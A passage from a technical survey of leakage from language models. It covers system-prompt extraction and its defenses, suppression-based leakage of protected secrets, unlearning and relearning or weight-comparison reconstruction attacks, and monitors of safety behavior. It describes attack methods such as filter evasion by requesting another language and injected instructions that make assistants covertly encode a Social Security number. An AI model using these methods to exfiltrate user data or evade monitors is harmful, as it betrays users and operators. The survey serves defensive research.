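Scores based on shared words can mislead even more. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. A version that tells the agent to refuse both tasks scores 0.84 on ROUGE-L, above the 0.80 that Kaneko and Baldwin counted as success. A reasonable paraphrase scores 0.27.

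A stolen prompt may help with later attacks, but the evidence for how much is weak. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a follow-up attack worked 13% of the time without a recovered prompt and 77% of the time with one, but they also worded the attack differently in the two cases. Adding text from a method that had recovered less than 1% of the keywords still raised the success rate to 41%, so much of the improvement may have come from the wording.

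### Instructions and rewritten prompts

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to reveal its instructions. In Zheng and colleagues' test with known prompts, this reduced the average similarity only from 0.72 to 0.68, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose slightly. A longer instruction that described the known attacks lowered the average to 0.59. Li and colleagues found a larger effect with GPT-4o, where a short instruction cut the share of keywords their attack recovered from 50% to 15%, but they had not designed the attack to get past defenses.

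Jawad and Brunel automated the search for better wording. Their method adds a short suffix, S, to the prompt, P, and tries to

minimize L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ

where L measures leakage, U measures how well the model still does its job, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of U. A language model proposes five suffixes. The software tests each one against 50 attacks and a set of ordinary questions, and the language model then writes five more based on the best so far. The search runs for up to ten rounds.

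They tested the result on 30 application prompts with 59 attacks that were not used in the search. The table shows how often, on average, a judge model found a paraphrase of the prompt in a reply.

| Defense | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Decoy prompt | 39% | 41% | 32% |
| Plain instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Output filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
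| Output filter, attacker asks for another language | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| Optimized suffix | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Optimized suffix, attacker asks for another language | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The optimized suffix did much better than a plain instruction, and the models answered ordinary questions roughly as well as before. But the success rates are averages over all 59 attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. At a 4% success rate, an attacker who tries all 59 will succeed more than twice per prompt on average.

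An operator can also use prompt obfuscation, which replaces the whole prompt with a version that has the same effect on the model but is hard for a person to understand. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, this cut exact recovery to 4% or less. Jawad and Brunel point out that such methods often need access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a commercial model doesn't have. Obfuscation also hides only the prompt's wording. If the original prompt made the assistant offer refunds, the rewritten one must too, and any customer can find that out by asking for a refund.

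### Filters on the replies

An output filter compares each reply with the system prompt before the user sees it. The one Jawad and Brunel tested blocked any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It worked well on two of the three models until the attacker asked for the prompt in another language. On GPT-4.1 mini, the attack's success rate then rose from 3% to 48%. Database operators had a similar problem when they made the noise they added depend on a query's wording.

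The filter can also leak information by blocking a reply, because its decision depends on the hidden text. A user who sees the block can conclude that some phrase in the reply matches the prompt. In the same way, an auditor's refusal could reveal which student had the top score.

PromptKeeper, a more elaborate defense, runs a statistical test on each reply to detect leakage. If a reply fails, the system generates another using a dummy prompt instead of refusing. However, a reply that ignores the operator's instructions could still be a clue.

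Nayan and colleagues compared several defenses against PLeak and LeakAgent. The ranges in the table cover both attacks and all four open models.

| Defense | Exact recovery | Overlap with the prompt (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.91–0.98 |
| Reminders before and after the user's message | 22–93% | 0.68–0.92 |
| Output filter | 0–19% | 0.34–0.66 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 0–4% | 0.13–0.61 |
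| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0.12–0.37 |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.12–0.52 |

### Detectors that read only the questions

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues designed, never reads the system prompt or the model's replies. It examines only the incoming questions, in three stages:

1. A small language model rates each question by itself and blocks obvious attempts at extraction.
2. The software links each question to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough.
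3. Once a linked group contains at least 30 questions, a statistical test checks whether its links add up to an unusually high total. If so, a neural network judges from the pattern of links whether the group is an attack or an ordinary conversation.

AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack questions that the researchers mixed with ordinary ones. Two existing detectors that judge each question separately caught about 35% and 72% of LeakAgent's questions.

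AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of ordinary questions, though the rate was below 1% in most of the single-question tests. One question in ten was an attack in these tests. If one in 1,000 were an attack in real use, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for every attack.

This is a form of query auditing, because the software keeps a history of a user's questions and examines them together. It is also vulnerable to collusion. Nayan and colleagues do not consider attackers who spread their questions over several accounts. The software also erases its history periodically, for instance every 24 hours.

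Nayan and colleagues do not mention simulatable auditing, but AdvGuard shares its main advantage. AdvGuard decides whether to refuse based only on the user's questions and on settings unrelated to the hidden prompt, so a refusal may reveal something about the detector, but it reveals nothing about the prompt. This would no longer be true if the operator tuned the detector using the real prompt.

Unlike a simulatable auditor, AdvGuard does not check what an answer could reveal before allowing it, so the model's answers to allowed questions can still leak information from the system prompt.

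### Harmless questions and suppression

Fairoze and colleagues measured how much such answers can leak by giving eight commercial models a random number of one, two, four or eight digits to protect. They asked the models to do harmless tasks, such as writing lists of random numbers, recipes and quizzes. For each model and number length, they collected replies for at least 1,000 secrets, trained a decoder (a small language model) to predict the secret from the replies, and tested it on held-out examples.

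The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, although some replies revealed that there were confidential instructions. But the decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. For eight-digit secrets, the decoder got at most 41% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked far less.

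These figures are the attacker's best results, taken from the most revealing task for each model and length. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. In the two-digit test, the decoder had also seen every test value during training, but an attacker can easily arrange that when there are only 100 possible values. The four-digit attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded with numbers that were not in the decoder's training data.

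That attack took 200,000 practice questions, which cost about $5,000, but it needed to ask the real target only one question per digit. The four replies leaked at least 10 of the secret's 13.3 bits on average. The attacker also needs to practice only once, since Fairoze and colleagues note that the same decoder can be used against every user of the model.

They explain most of this leakage by suppression. A model that has to keep 47 secret tends to avoid writing 47, even in a list of random numbers. They measure this as

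suppression = 1 − P(secret)/P(chance)

P(secret) is the fraction of numbers in the replies with the same length as the protected number that match it, and P(chance) is 1% for a two-digit number. A score of 0 means the protected number appears as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means it never appears.

Suppose a model chooses two-digit numbers evenly but never writes 47. In a list of 100 numbers, about 36 other values will be missing by chance, so the absence of 47 shows little. In a list of 1,000, 47 will almost certainly be the only value missing. Real models don't choose numbers evenly, so the attacker first has to learn how often each model normally chooses each number.

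The best evidence for this explanation comes from a test in which the prompt contained several numbers of the same length but protected only one. With four of the six models in this test, the decoder found the protected number far more often than chance. It did no better than guessing on the unprotected ones.

Suppression and leakage also rise together across the eight models, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically). Most of this comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that leak little. Among the three models that the paper counts as leaky in this comparison, the correlation is 0.50. That is no evidence of a relationship, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, and every one gives a correlation of at least 0.50 in one direction or the other. Opus 4.6 suppresses its secret less than GPT-5.4 does (0.63 against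 0.69) but leaks more.

Secrets can also leak through text that contains no numbers. In a test with one-digit secrets and requests from real users, Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder still identified Opus 4.6's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

### Stronger wording and the limits of the attack

Stronger instructions can make this leakage worse. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder to recover two-digit secrets from replies given under one confidentiality instruction, then tested it on replies given under four others. Under a long, formal policy, the decoder got 64% of Opus 4.6's digits right. Under a one-line request for privacy, it got 5%, worse than guessing. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

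The test used only ten secrets, and a decoder trained on the milder wording might have done better, so the low figures don't prove that a mild instruction is safe. Operators also face a trade-off, because detailed instructions gave some protection against attempts to extract the prompt itself.

The attack requires practice on a similar model, knowledge of the secret's length, and a prompt that singles out the value to protect, since a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. Fairoze and colleagues used random numbers and did not try to recover free text.

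They did find a weaker effect with personal facts. A decoder used routine text written by Opus 4.6 to judge which facts about a user had been in the model's context. It detected 64% of the facts that were there, but also flagged 32% of those that weren't. All the facts came from a single user profile.

An attacker who can plant instructions in what the model reads can do more. In another experiment, such instructions made personal assistants encode a Social Security number in harmless-looking features of their replies. Fairoze and colleagues recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model revealed the number when asked directly. A simple output filter might have caught Opus 4.6, which also wrote the number out openly in 69 trials, but Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it openly.

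### Query restriction, auditing and noise

There are no query sets to measure here, so the closest substitute for a minimum query set size is to refuse questions about the prompt, but Fairoze and colleagues' attack never mentions the prompt. Banning requests for random numbers would block the most revealing tasks, but the test with the digits removed shows that ordinary requests also leak information.

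Exact auditing is impossible because nobody can write a model's replies as equations with the hidden text as the unknown. A detector such as AdvGuard instead looks for suspicious patterns. This is effective against attackers who make many similar attempts, but much less likely to stop someone who practices elsewhere and then sends the target four questions. Nayan and colleagues did not test AdvGuard against this kind of attack, and its analysis of linked questions doesn't begin until a group contains 30 questions.

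An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a question, as with a statistical database. Models already choose their words at random, and Fairoze and colleagues collected all their replies at a temperature of 1.0, yet the secrets still leaked. An operator could store each reply and return it whenever the same question is repeated. Like consistent noise in a database, this would protect against simple repetition but not rewording. Fairoze and colleagues did not test whether adding more noise or making all replies the same length would help.

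For a secret with few possible values, they suggest training the model to write every value equally often, including the protected one. This would remove the difference in frequency that reveals the protected value. They don't know how to do the same for free text, because nobody can list all the possible secrets.

### Differential privacy for a model's context

Some prompts contain examples that show the model how to do a task, a technique called in-context learning. A hospital might include 100 past cases, each labeled "urgent" or "routine", and ask the model to label a new one. Each patient's record is one among many, the situation differential privacy was designed for. Here, its definition compares two sets of examples that differ in one record.

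One private method works by voting:

1. The software divides the 100 cases into 20 groups of five.
2. It asks the model the same question 20 times, each time with a different group in the prompt.
3. It counts the answers, adds random noise to each count and returns the answer with the highest total.

Suppose 15 groups answer "urgent" and 5 answer "routine". Changing one patient's record affects only one group, so the vote can shift to 14–6 or 16–4 at most. A little noise hides that difference and usually leaves the majority unchanged. Each new question uses more of the privacy budget, as in a database.

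Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, audited methods like this one. In each run, they tossed a coin to decide whether to add an invented record to the examples. They then asked a question designed to reveal the record and guessed from the answer whether it was there. Guesses that are right 50% of the time indicate no leakage, and guesses that are always right indicate complete leakage. The results also give a minimum for ε:

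ε ≥ ln(detection rate / false-alarm rate)

If the auditor detects the record 90% of the time when it is present and reports it 10% of the time when it is absent, ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2, even if the designer claimed a smaller value. An audit can't prove that a method is safe, because a better question might reveal more.

Instructions to keep the examples private gave no protection against this audit, and neither did a second model that checked each answer for private information. The second model did stop a cruder attack that simply asked for private data, so a designer who tried only that attack would have thought the defense worked.

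The differentially private methods leaked less when the budget was small, as the theory predicts, but they were less accurate than ordinary prompting. Some accuracy was lost even without noise, because each group contains only a fraction of the examples. Choi and colleagues concluded that existing methods offer a poor trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

Voting can't protect the operator's own instructions. If a shop put its refund policy in only one of the 20 groups, the other 19 would outvote it. If the policy is in every group, changing it can change all 20 votes.

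Any other differentially private method faces the same conflict. Suppose a shop's prompt makes its assistant offer a refund 99% of the time. With an ε of 1, changing the prompt can raise the chance of no offer from 1% to at most 2.7%. The assistant would therefore still offer refunds more than 97% of the time even if the new prompt forbade them.

The operator could apply the definition to one detail, such as a door code, and leave the rest of the prompt unprotected. The model's answers would then have to be almost the same whatever the code was, so the model would have little use for it, and the operator could protect it perfectly by leaving it out of the prompt.

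### What to keep out of a prompt

Passwords, access keys and identity numbers should never be in a system prompt. They are short, one correct guess can do serious harm, and the model rarely needs them. Ordinary software can store a password and log in when the model sends a request.

Other customers' records don't belong in a system prompt either. The software should check who is asking and give the model only what that person may see. Permission rules also shouldn't exist only in the prompt. If a shop allows refunds only up to $100, its payment system should enforce the limit, so that a customer who talks the assistant into offering more still can't get it.

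Personal assistants are a harder case because a user may want help with the same calendar or health record that needs protection. Their designers can load only the files a task requires into the model's context, especially when someone other than the user will read the reply.

Instructions about tone, products and procedures can stay in the prompt. The model has to act on them, so users will learn much of what they contain anyway.

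## Protecting unlearned content, 2023–2026

An operator can keep a password out of a system prompt, but a developer may discover only after training that a model has learned someone's medical details or a copyrighted book. Nobody can find and delete that information in a model the way a database's keeper would delete a record. Developers instead use two very different methods and call both "unlearning". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls them removal and suppression.

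### Removal and suppression

Removal eliminates the data's influence on the model. The closest equivalent to deleting a record is to delete the documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is usually too expensive for a large model. Some methods make it cheaper by organizing the training in advance so that the developer has to redo only part of it. Others adjust the existing model and include a proof that the result is close to a retrained one, but Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of these for simpler kinds of model.

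Suppression leaves the influence of the unwanted text in the model but makes the model less likely to show it. The developer trains the model further to avoid the text, or puts a filter around the model. This is like refusing questions about a patient whose record is still in the database. Most unlearning methods for language models use suppression.

Suppression can stop a model from producing text while leaving that text in the model. Retraining without the text removes it, but the retrained model may still produce a phone number it never saw, because it has learned from other examples what phone numbers look like.

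The formal definition of unlearning concerns removal. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, put it in words: the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained without the data. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Let A be the training method, D all the data, F the part to forget and U the unlearning method. The approximate version has the same form as differential privacy. For every set S of possible models,

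Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same must be true with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

A model can meet this definition and still give the "forgotten" answer, as long as a model never trained on the data would give it just as often. The definition also covers only the new model, so it doesn't protect against someone who kept the old one.

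### Asking the same question many times

Suppose an unlearned model gives the forgotten answer once in every 1,000 replies. If the replies are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of revealing unlearned content in each reply, a developer who tests the question once will almost certainly conclude that the unlearning worked. The chance that the content appears at least once rises to 63% after 1,000 replies and 95% after 3,000.

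Standard tests are even less likely to find the answer, because they usually make the model choose the most likely token at every step. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 200 replies to each question. They used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, which a model can know about only from training on this collection. It is also practical to retrain a small model without some of these authors. The table shows the average chance that at least one reply contained the right answer.

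| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

NPO is a common method that trains a model to treat the answers it should forget as bad ones. The retrained model scored 62.2% without having seen the answers, so most of NPO's 74.5% could come from lucky guesses rather than failed unlearning. In another test, models had to say which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route to Hel. The retrained model had not seen the article, yet one of its 64 replies gave the right answer, 669. An attacker who collects 128 replies must also work out which of them is true.

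Reisizadeh and colleagues designed RULE, which repeatedly samples the model's replies, finds those that leak and trains the model to avoid them. It suppresses the answers very well. But a model that never saw the data would guess right far more often, so RULE does not meet the formal definition of unlearning. The unusual lack of right answers could also show an attacker what the developer wanted to hide, just as an attacker can infer that 47 is the secret number if a model avoids writing it.

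Random noise protects the records in a database, but randomness in a model's choice of words helps an attacker, because it occasionally produces an unlikely answer. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the TOFU models to their most likely tokens, leakage hardly rose with the number of replies. A provider can impose that setting on a model it runs, but an attacker with the weights can choose a different one. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model appeared to have unlearned 82% of people's years of birth under one method of choosing tokens, but only 3% under another.

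### A little more training

Someone who can train an unlearned model further may be able to undo the unlearning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that a single pass through as few as 20 of the forgotten examples made a model with 7 billion parameters give harmful answers again. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut another model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0, and further training brought it back to 78.2. Jailbreaks and three other ways of recovering the material had failed on that model, so a developer who tried only those would have thought the model was safe.

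Training on forgotten examples could simply teach the material again. Recovery is better evidence that the knowledge was still there if the new training data don't contain the answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten of TOFU's authors and then tried to recover their names with two kinds of harmless data:

- other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born
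- questions about the names of different authors, worded like the forgotten ones

The similarly worded questions worked much better. In one case, they brought back forgotten names after a few training steps, while facts about the same authors recovered nothing even after many. Yoon and colleagues concluded that sentence structure matters more than topic. They also re-examined an earlier study that had found the opposite, and saw that its on-topic datasets were larger, which gave the model more training. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps, meaningless filler text restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

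Harmless data don't always restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few forgotten or related examples fully restored it, but unrelated ones did not. Whether the knowledge returns probably depends on both the unlearning method and the data.

Yoon and colleagues reworded the target questions in many ways before unlearning them, which reduced later recovery of the unlearned content. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the weakness of most methods to the fact that they mainly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. The paper's own method concentrates on weaker patterns.

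A model can also resist this attack because it no longer works properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two that still worked well regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous topics after modest retraining. Others regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

### Comparing the model before and after

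In 1989 Adam and Wortmann warned that frequent new versions of a database might let snoopers exploit the differences "in ways that are difficult to foresee". Retraining a model without someone's data produces a second version that differs from the first by that person's data. An attacker can try to learn about the removed data by comparing the two versions, just as one could find a student's contribution to a class total by comparing the totals from before and after the student left.

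*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this subtraction with linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose a hospital uses the number of medicines patients take to predict how many nights they will stay. Its four patients take 0, 1, 2 and 3 medicines and stay 0, 1, 2 and 0 nights. The fourth asks the hospital to delete her data, so the hospital fits a new line to the other three patients' data.

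| | Before deletion | After deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights predicted with no medicines | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Extra nights per medicine | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |

The attacker sees both lines but none of the records. To interpret the change, the attacker also needs the number of patients (4), the sum of their medicines (6) and the sum of the squares (14), all from before the deletion. The attacker then calculates

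14 × (−0.9) + 6 × 0.6 = −9

6 × (−0.9) + 4 × 0.6 = −3

The second result is always the deleted patient's actual stay minus the stay the new line predicts for her. The first is that difference multiplied by the number of medicines she took. Here the first is −9 and the second is −3, so she took −9 ÷ −3 = 3 medicines. The new line predicts 3 nights for her, so she stayed 3 − 3 = 0 nights.

A real attacker wouldn't know the three totals but could estimate their proportions from public data about similar people, which is enough to find the medicines. Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions. They extended the method to simple image classifiers, where the rebuilt pictures closely resembled the deleted ones.

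The developer in these experiments retrained the model completely each time, so the attack works even when unlearning is exact. In a separate test on a regression that predicted income, existing attacks did barely better than guessing whether a person's data were in the training set. A person may therefore be safer before asking for deletion than afterward. The attacker doesn't always need to see the model's parameters. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) had already shown that an attacker who only queries the model before and after a deletion can recover the deleted record completely if the model answers by looking up the most similar training example.

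Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, adapted the idea to language models. Their attacker knows the start of a forgotten passage and can see the probabilities that both versions give to each possible next word. The attack favors words that became less likely after the deletion:

score = log p(after) + w × (log p(before) − log p(after))

Suppose w is 2 and a patient's record continues with either "asthma" or "flu". The old model gave "asthma" a probability of 20% and the new one gives it 10%, while "flu" has 30% in both. Without the logarithms, "asthma" scores 0.1 × 2², or 0.4, and "flu" scores 0.3. The attack therefore chooses "asthma", although either model alone would have chosen "flu".

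The table shows how often each method completed a passage exactly.

| Forgotten data | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Simulated medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

For Llama 2, most of the danger came from the old model, and comparing it with the retrained model added little. An attacker who saved log-probabilities from an earlier attempt doesn't need a copy of the old model. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated data during retraining reduced the attack's success only slightly.

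*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs the model's weights from before and after unlearning, but no part of the forgotten text. It applies to approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the old model. Each token has a list of numbers in the model's first layer, and unlearning changes the lists for the tokens it involves. The attack uses these changes to identify a short vocabulary, then builds sentences one token at a time, keeping those to which the old model assigns high probability and the new one assigns low probability. On TOFU it fully recovered 61% to 96% of the forgotten texts, depending on the model and the unlearning method.

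### Rebuilding the content from what remains

A model can also reconstruct unlearned material from information it retains. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has perfectly unlearned the concept of a tiger. It retains the concept of a cat, as well as the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs to recognize a zebra. If a user tells it that a tiger is a big, striped cat, it can then reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove information that the model needs for permitted subjects.

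A user can also paste the missing text into the conversation or let the model find it with a search tool. Unlearning changes the information stored in a model's weights, but in both cases the model can get the text from its context instead.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that this can work but don't measure how often it does. Supplying information in the prompt was one of the methods that failed in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, so an unlearned model may be unable to use the facts it receives. However, that test covered one 6-billion-parameter model, and more capable models are probably better at reasoning from a description.

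### Filtering the training data

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. For the last stage of training, a second version used a small language model to keep some harmless documents that contained those terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

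The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored much lower on questions about hazardous biology, and no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of choosing from a list. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which attackers could usually undo within a few hundred steps.

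Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted topics. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly undid it but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had never learned it.

Other results from 2025 suggest that filtering works better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues also got lasting results by training small models on filtered data. But two studies that filtered out toxic and harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude or to comply with harmful requests from many sources, whereas precise scientific facts come from relatively few documents.

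Filtering has other limits:

- The filtered models answered well when they were given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and supplied text.
- The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could train for longer. Good training material may be harder to get, since the hazardous-biology dataset and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make.
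- The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.
- A broad filter also removes useful science.

Filtering also comes too late for a person who asks for deletion after training. The developer can only filter that person's data out of the next model, and anyone who still has the previous one can compare the two.

### What a provider can add

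A provider that runs the model on its own computers can prevent several of these attacks. Users can't compare weights because they don't have access to them, and they can't train the model further unless the provider offers that as a service. Hiding log-probabilities also makes it much harder to compare versions of the model and, as Kaneko and Baldwin found, raises the number of questions an attacker needs to recover unlearned text.

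Limiting the number of questions per account helps against repeated sampling. If the forgotten answer appears once in 1,000 replies, an attacker limited to 100 questions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Using ten accounts raises that chance to 63%. The provider can look for the same question across accounts, although an attacker can reword it.

An exact audit is impossible, as it is for system prompts, so the provider would have to check replies with a filter that can recognize the forbidden material. If someone has asked a company to erase a medical record, keeping a copy to check replies against defeats much of the purpose. Refusals can also reveal information. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a malicious user may learn which chemical recipes are dangerous by seeing which requests are rejected.

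Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested 11 unlearning methods on four requirements: forgetting the data, keeping other abilities, hiding from outsiders what the model has forgotten, and giving the provider evidence of the deletion. No method met all four. Their solution relies on suppression alone. The original model drafts each reply, and the software rejects any draft to which that model assigns a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. This improved most of the results, but the deleted data still influence the model that writes the replies, and anyone who stole that model would have everything it learned, including from the deleted data.

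Adding noise when training the first model can protect against comparisons. If that model is differentially private, comparing it with a later one trained without a particular patient's record reveals very little about that record. Bertran and colleagues recommend this approach. Wu and colleagues instead added noise during the retraining. Enough noise reduced the attack's success to about that of an attack on the old model alone, but it left the new model barely more useful than it was before training on the dataset. Differential privacy also can't hide a subject that appears in thousands of documents, because its guarantee weakens with each additional document.

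Once a developer publishes a model's weights, query limits, audits and noisy answers give no protection. Anyone can run a private copy, query it without limit, read its exact probabilities and train it further, and the developer will have no log of this. The developer also can't recall old versions. Any remaining protection has to come from how the developer trained the model, including which documents it left out.

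## Protecting safety behavior, 2023–2026

Filtering dangerous facts out of training data also removes useful science, so a developer may leave dangerous knowledge in a model and rely on refusals to guard it. The developer then has to protect both that knowledge and the rule that determines which requests the model refuses. An attacker may piece together the knowledge or work out the rule, and can do either without the other.

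### Judging all the answers together

Most safety tests check whether a model can be made to give a forbidden answer. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can pass every such test and still be unsafe, because people can combine permitted answers. Glukhov and other researchers had made a similar point in 2023. The 2024 paper compares the problem to early attempts to protect personal data by removing names from records. Those attempts failed because unusual combinations of harmless facts still identified people, and censoring replies one at a time has the same weakness.

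The paper therefore judges a model by what an observer can infer from all its answers. Let p₀ be the observer's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₁ the confidence afterward. The leakage is

p₁ × log₂(p₁/p₀)

If the observer's confidence in a forbidden answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it leaks only 0.03 bits because the observer still has very little confidence in the answer. Unlike mutual information, this measure counts only confidence in forbidden answers, so a model that convinces an attacker of something harmless leaks nothing.

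In their experiments, combining answers to harmless-looking questions gave attackers more forbidden knowledge than a standard jailbreak did, and set off filters less often.

### A limit on total leakage

Glukhov and colleagues call a defense safe if it keeps the expected leakage over k exchanges below a chosen limit. The limit must hold for the worst set of k questions and for every attacker whose starting beliefs belong to a set the provider specifies.

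Nobody can check every combination of k questions, so the paper offers a shortcut. If no single reply leaks more than ε, then

total leakage ≤ kε + D

D measures how closely the replies depend on each other once the secret is known. It is needed because two replies can each reveal almost nothing about the secret but together reveal all of it, like the two totals in a tracker attack. According to the paper, D is zero if the secret completely determines every reply, so the leaks add up, as in a privacy budget.

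This shortcut fails in some simple cases. Suppose a forbidden question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only A would be dangerous to know. An attacker thinks A has a 10% chance of being right and B and C a 45% chance each. The model answers only two questions about the subject, both truthfully.

| Questions answered | Expected leakage |
|---|---|
| "Is it B?" | 0.086 bits |
| "Is it C?" | 0.086 bits |
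| Both | 0.332 bits |

The two answers together leak almost twice the sum of their separate leaks, although D is zero. After one "no", the attacker's confidence in A rises only from 10% to 18%, which counts as a very small leak. After the second, it jumps to 100%. The measure gives little weight to early steps, when the attacker is still unsure, so adding the separate scores underestimates the total. Mutual information can be added across answers because it counts every change in belief. A provider that uses a budget should therefore limit mutual information, even though this also restricts some harmless answers.

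### Random blanks and lost usefulness

To show that a defense could meet such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapted a survey technique related to the one behind the randomized yes-or-no values of the 1980s. The software gives the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. If L is the most that any single reply could leak, it sets

t = ε/L

or t = 1 if L is already below ε. The blanks reveal nothing, because the software decides when to send one without looking at the question or the reply.

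Suppose the worst reply would leak 2 bits and the provider allows 0.5 bits per reply. Users then get a real reply a quarter of the time. If the provider instead wants to keep 100 replies within a total of 1 bit, and the leaks add up, each reply can leak only 0.01 bits, so the software must blank out 199 of every 200 replies. If blanks are worthless, the model keeps exactly the fraction t of its usefulness, where t is the share of replies that are real.

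Glukhov and colleagues also proved that every defense that meets their limit restricts what honest users can learn. An honest user can learn at most ε, plus whatever part of their question the dangerous answer wouldn't settle, plus whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers. A nurse who asks how much of a medicine is an overdose wants the same number as a poisoner, so a defense that hides it from the poisoner must also hide it from the nurse. Someone who asks about the medicine's history loses much less.

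The guarantee covers only attackers whose starting beliefs are in the set the provider chose, so an expert who already has most of the pieces may fall outside it. Differential privacy needs no such assumption about attackers. The provider must also list the forbidden questions in advance and know L, which requires finding the most revealing reply to any possible prompt. Nobody can calculate that for a large language model. The experiments tested the attack but not the random blanks, so the defense is more useful as evidence of what a guarantee would require than as a practical proposal.

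### From single messages to whole conversations

Providers use monitors to estimate whether a user is doing something harmful. Anthropic's first such monitors checked the question and the reply separately. A reply can look innocent by itself but mean something else in context, so the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reads them together while the model is still writing.

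This increased the filter's computation by about 50%. To reduce it, they added a probe, a very small classifier that reuses calculations the model has already made. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The final system needed less than a fortieth of the computation and flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation.

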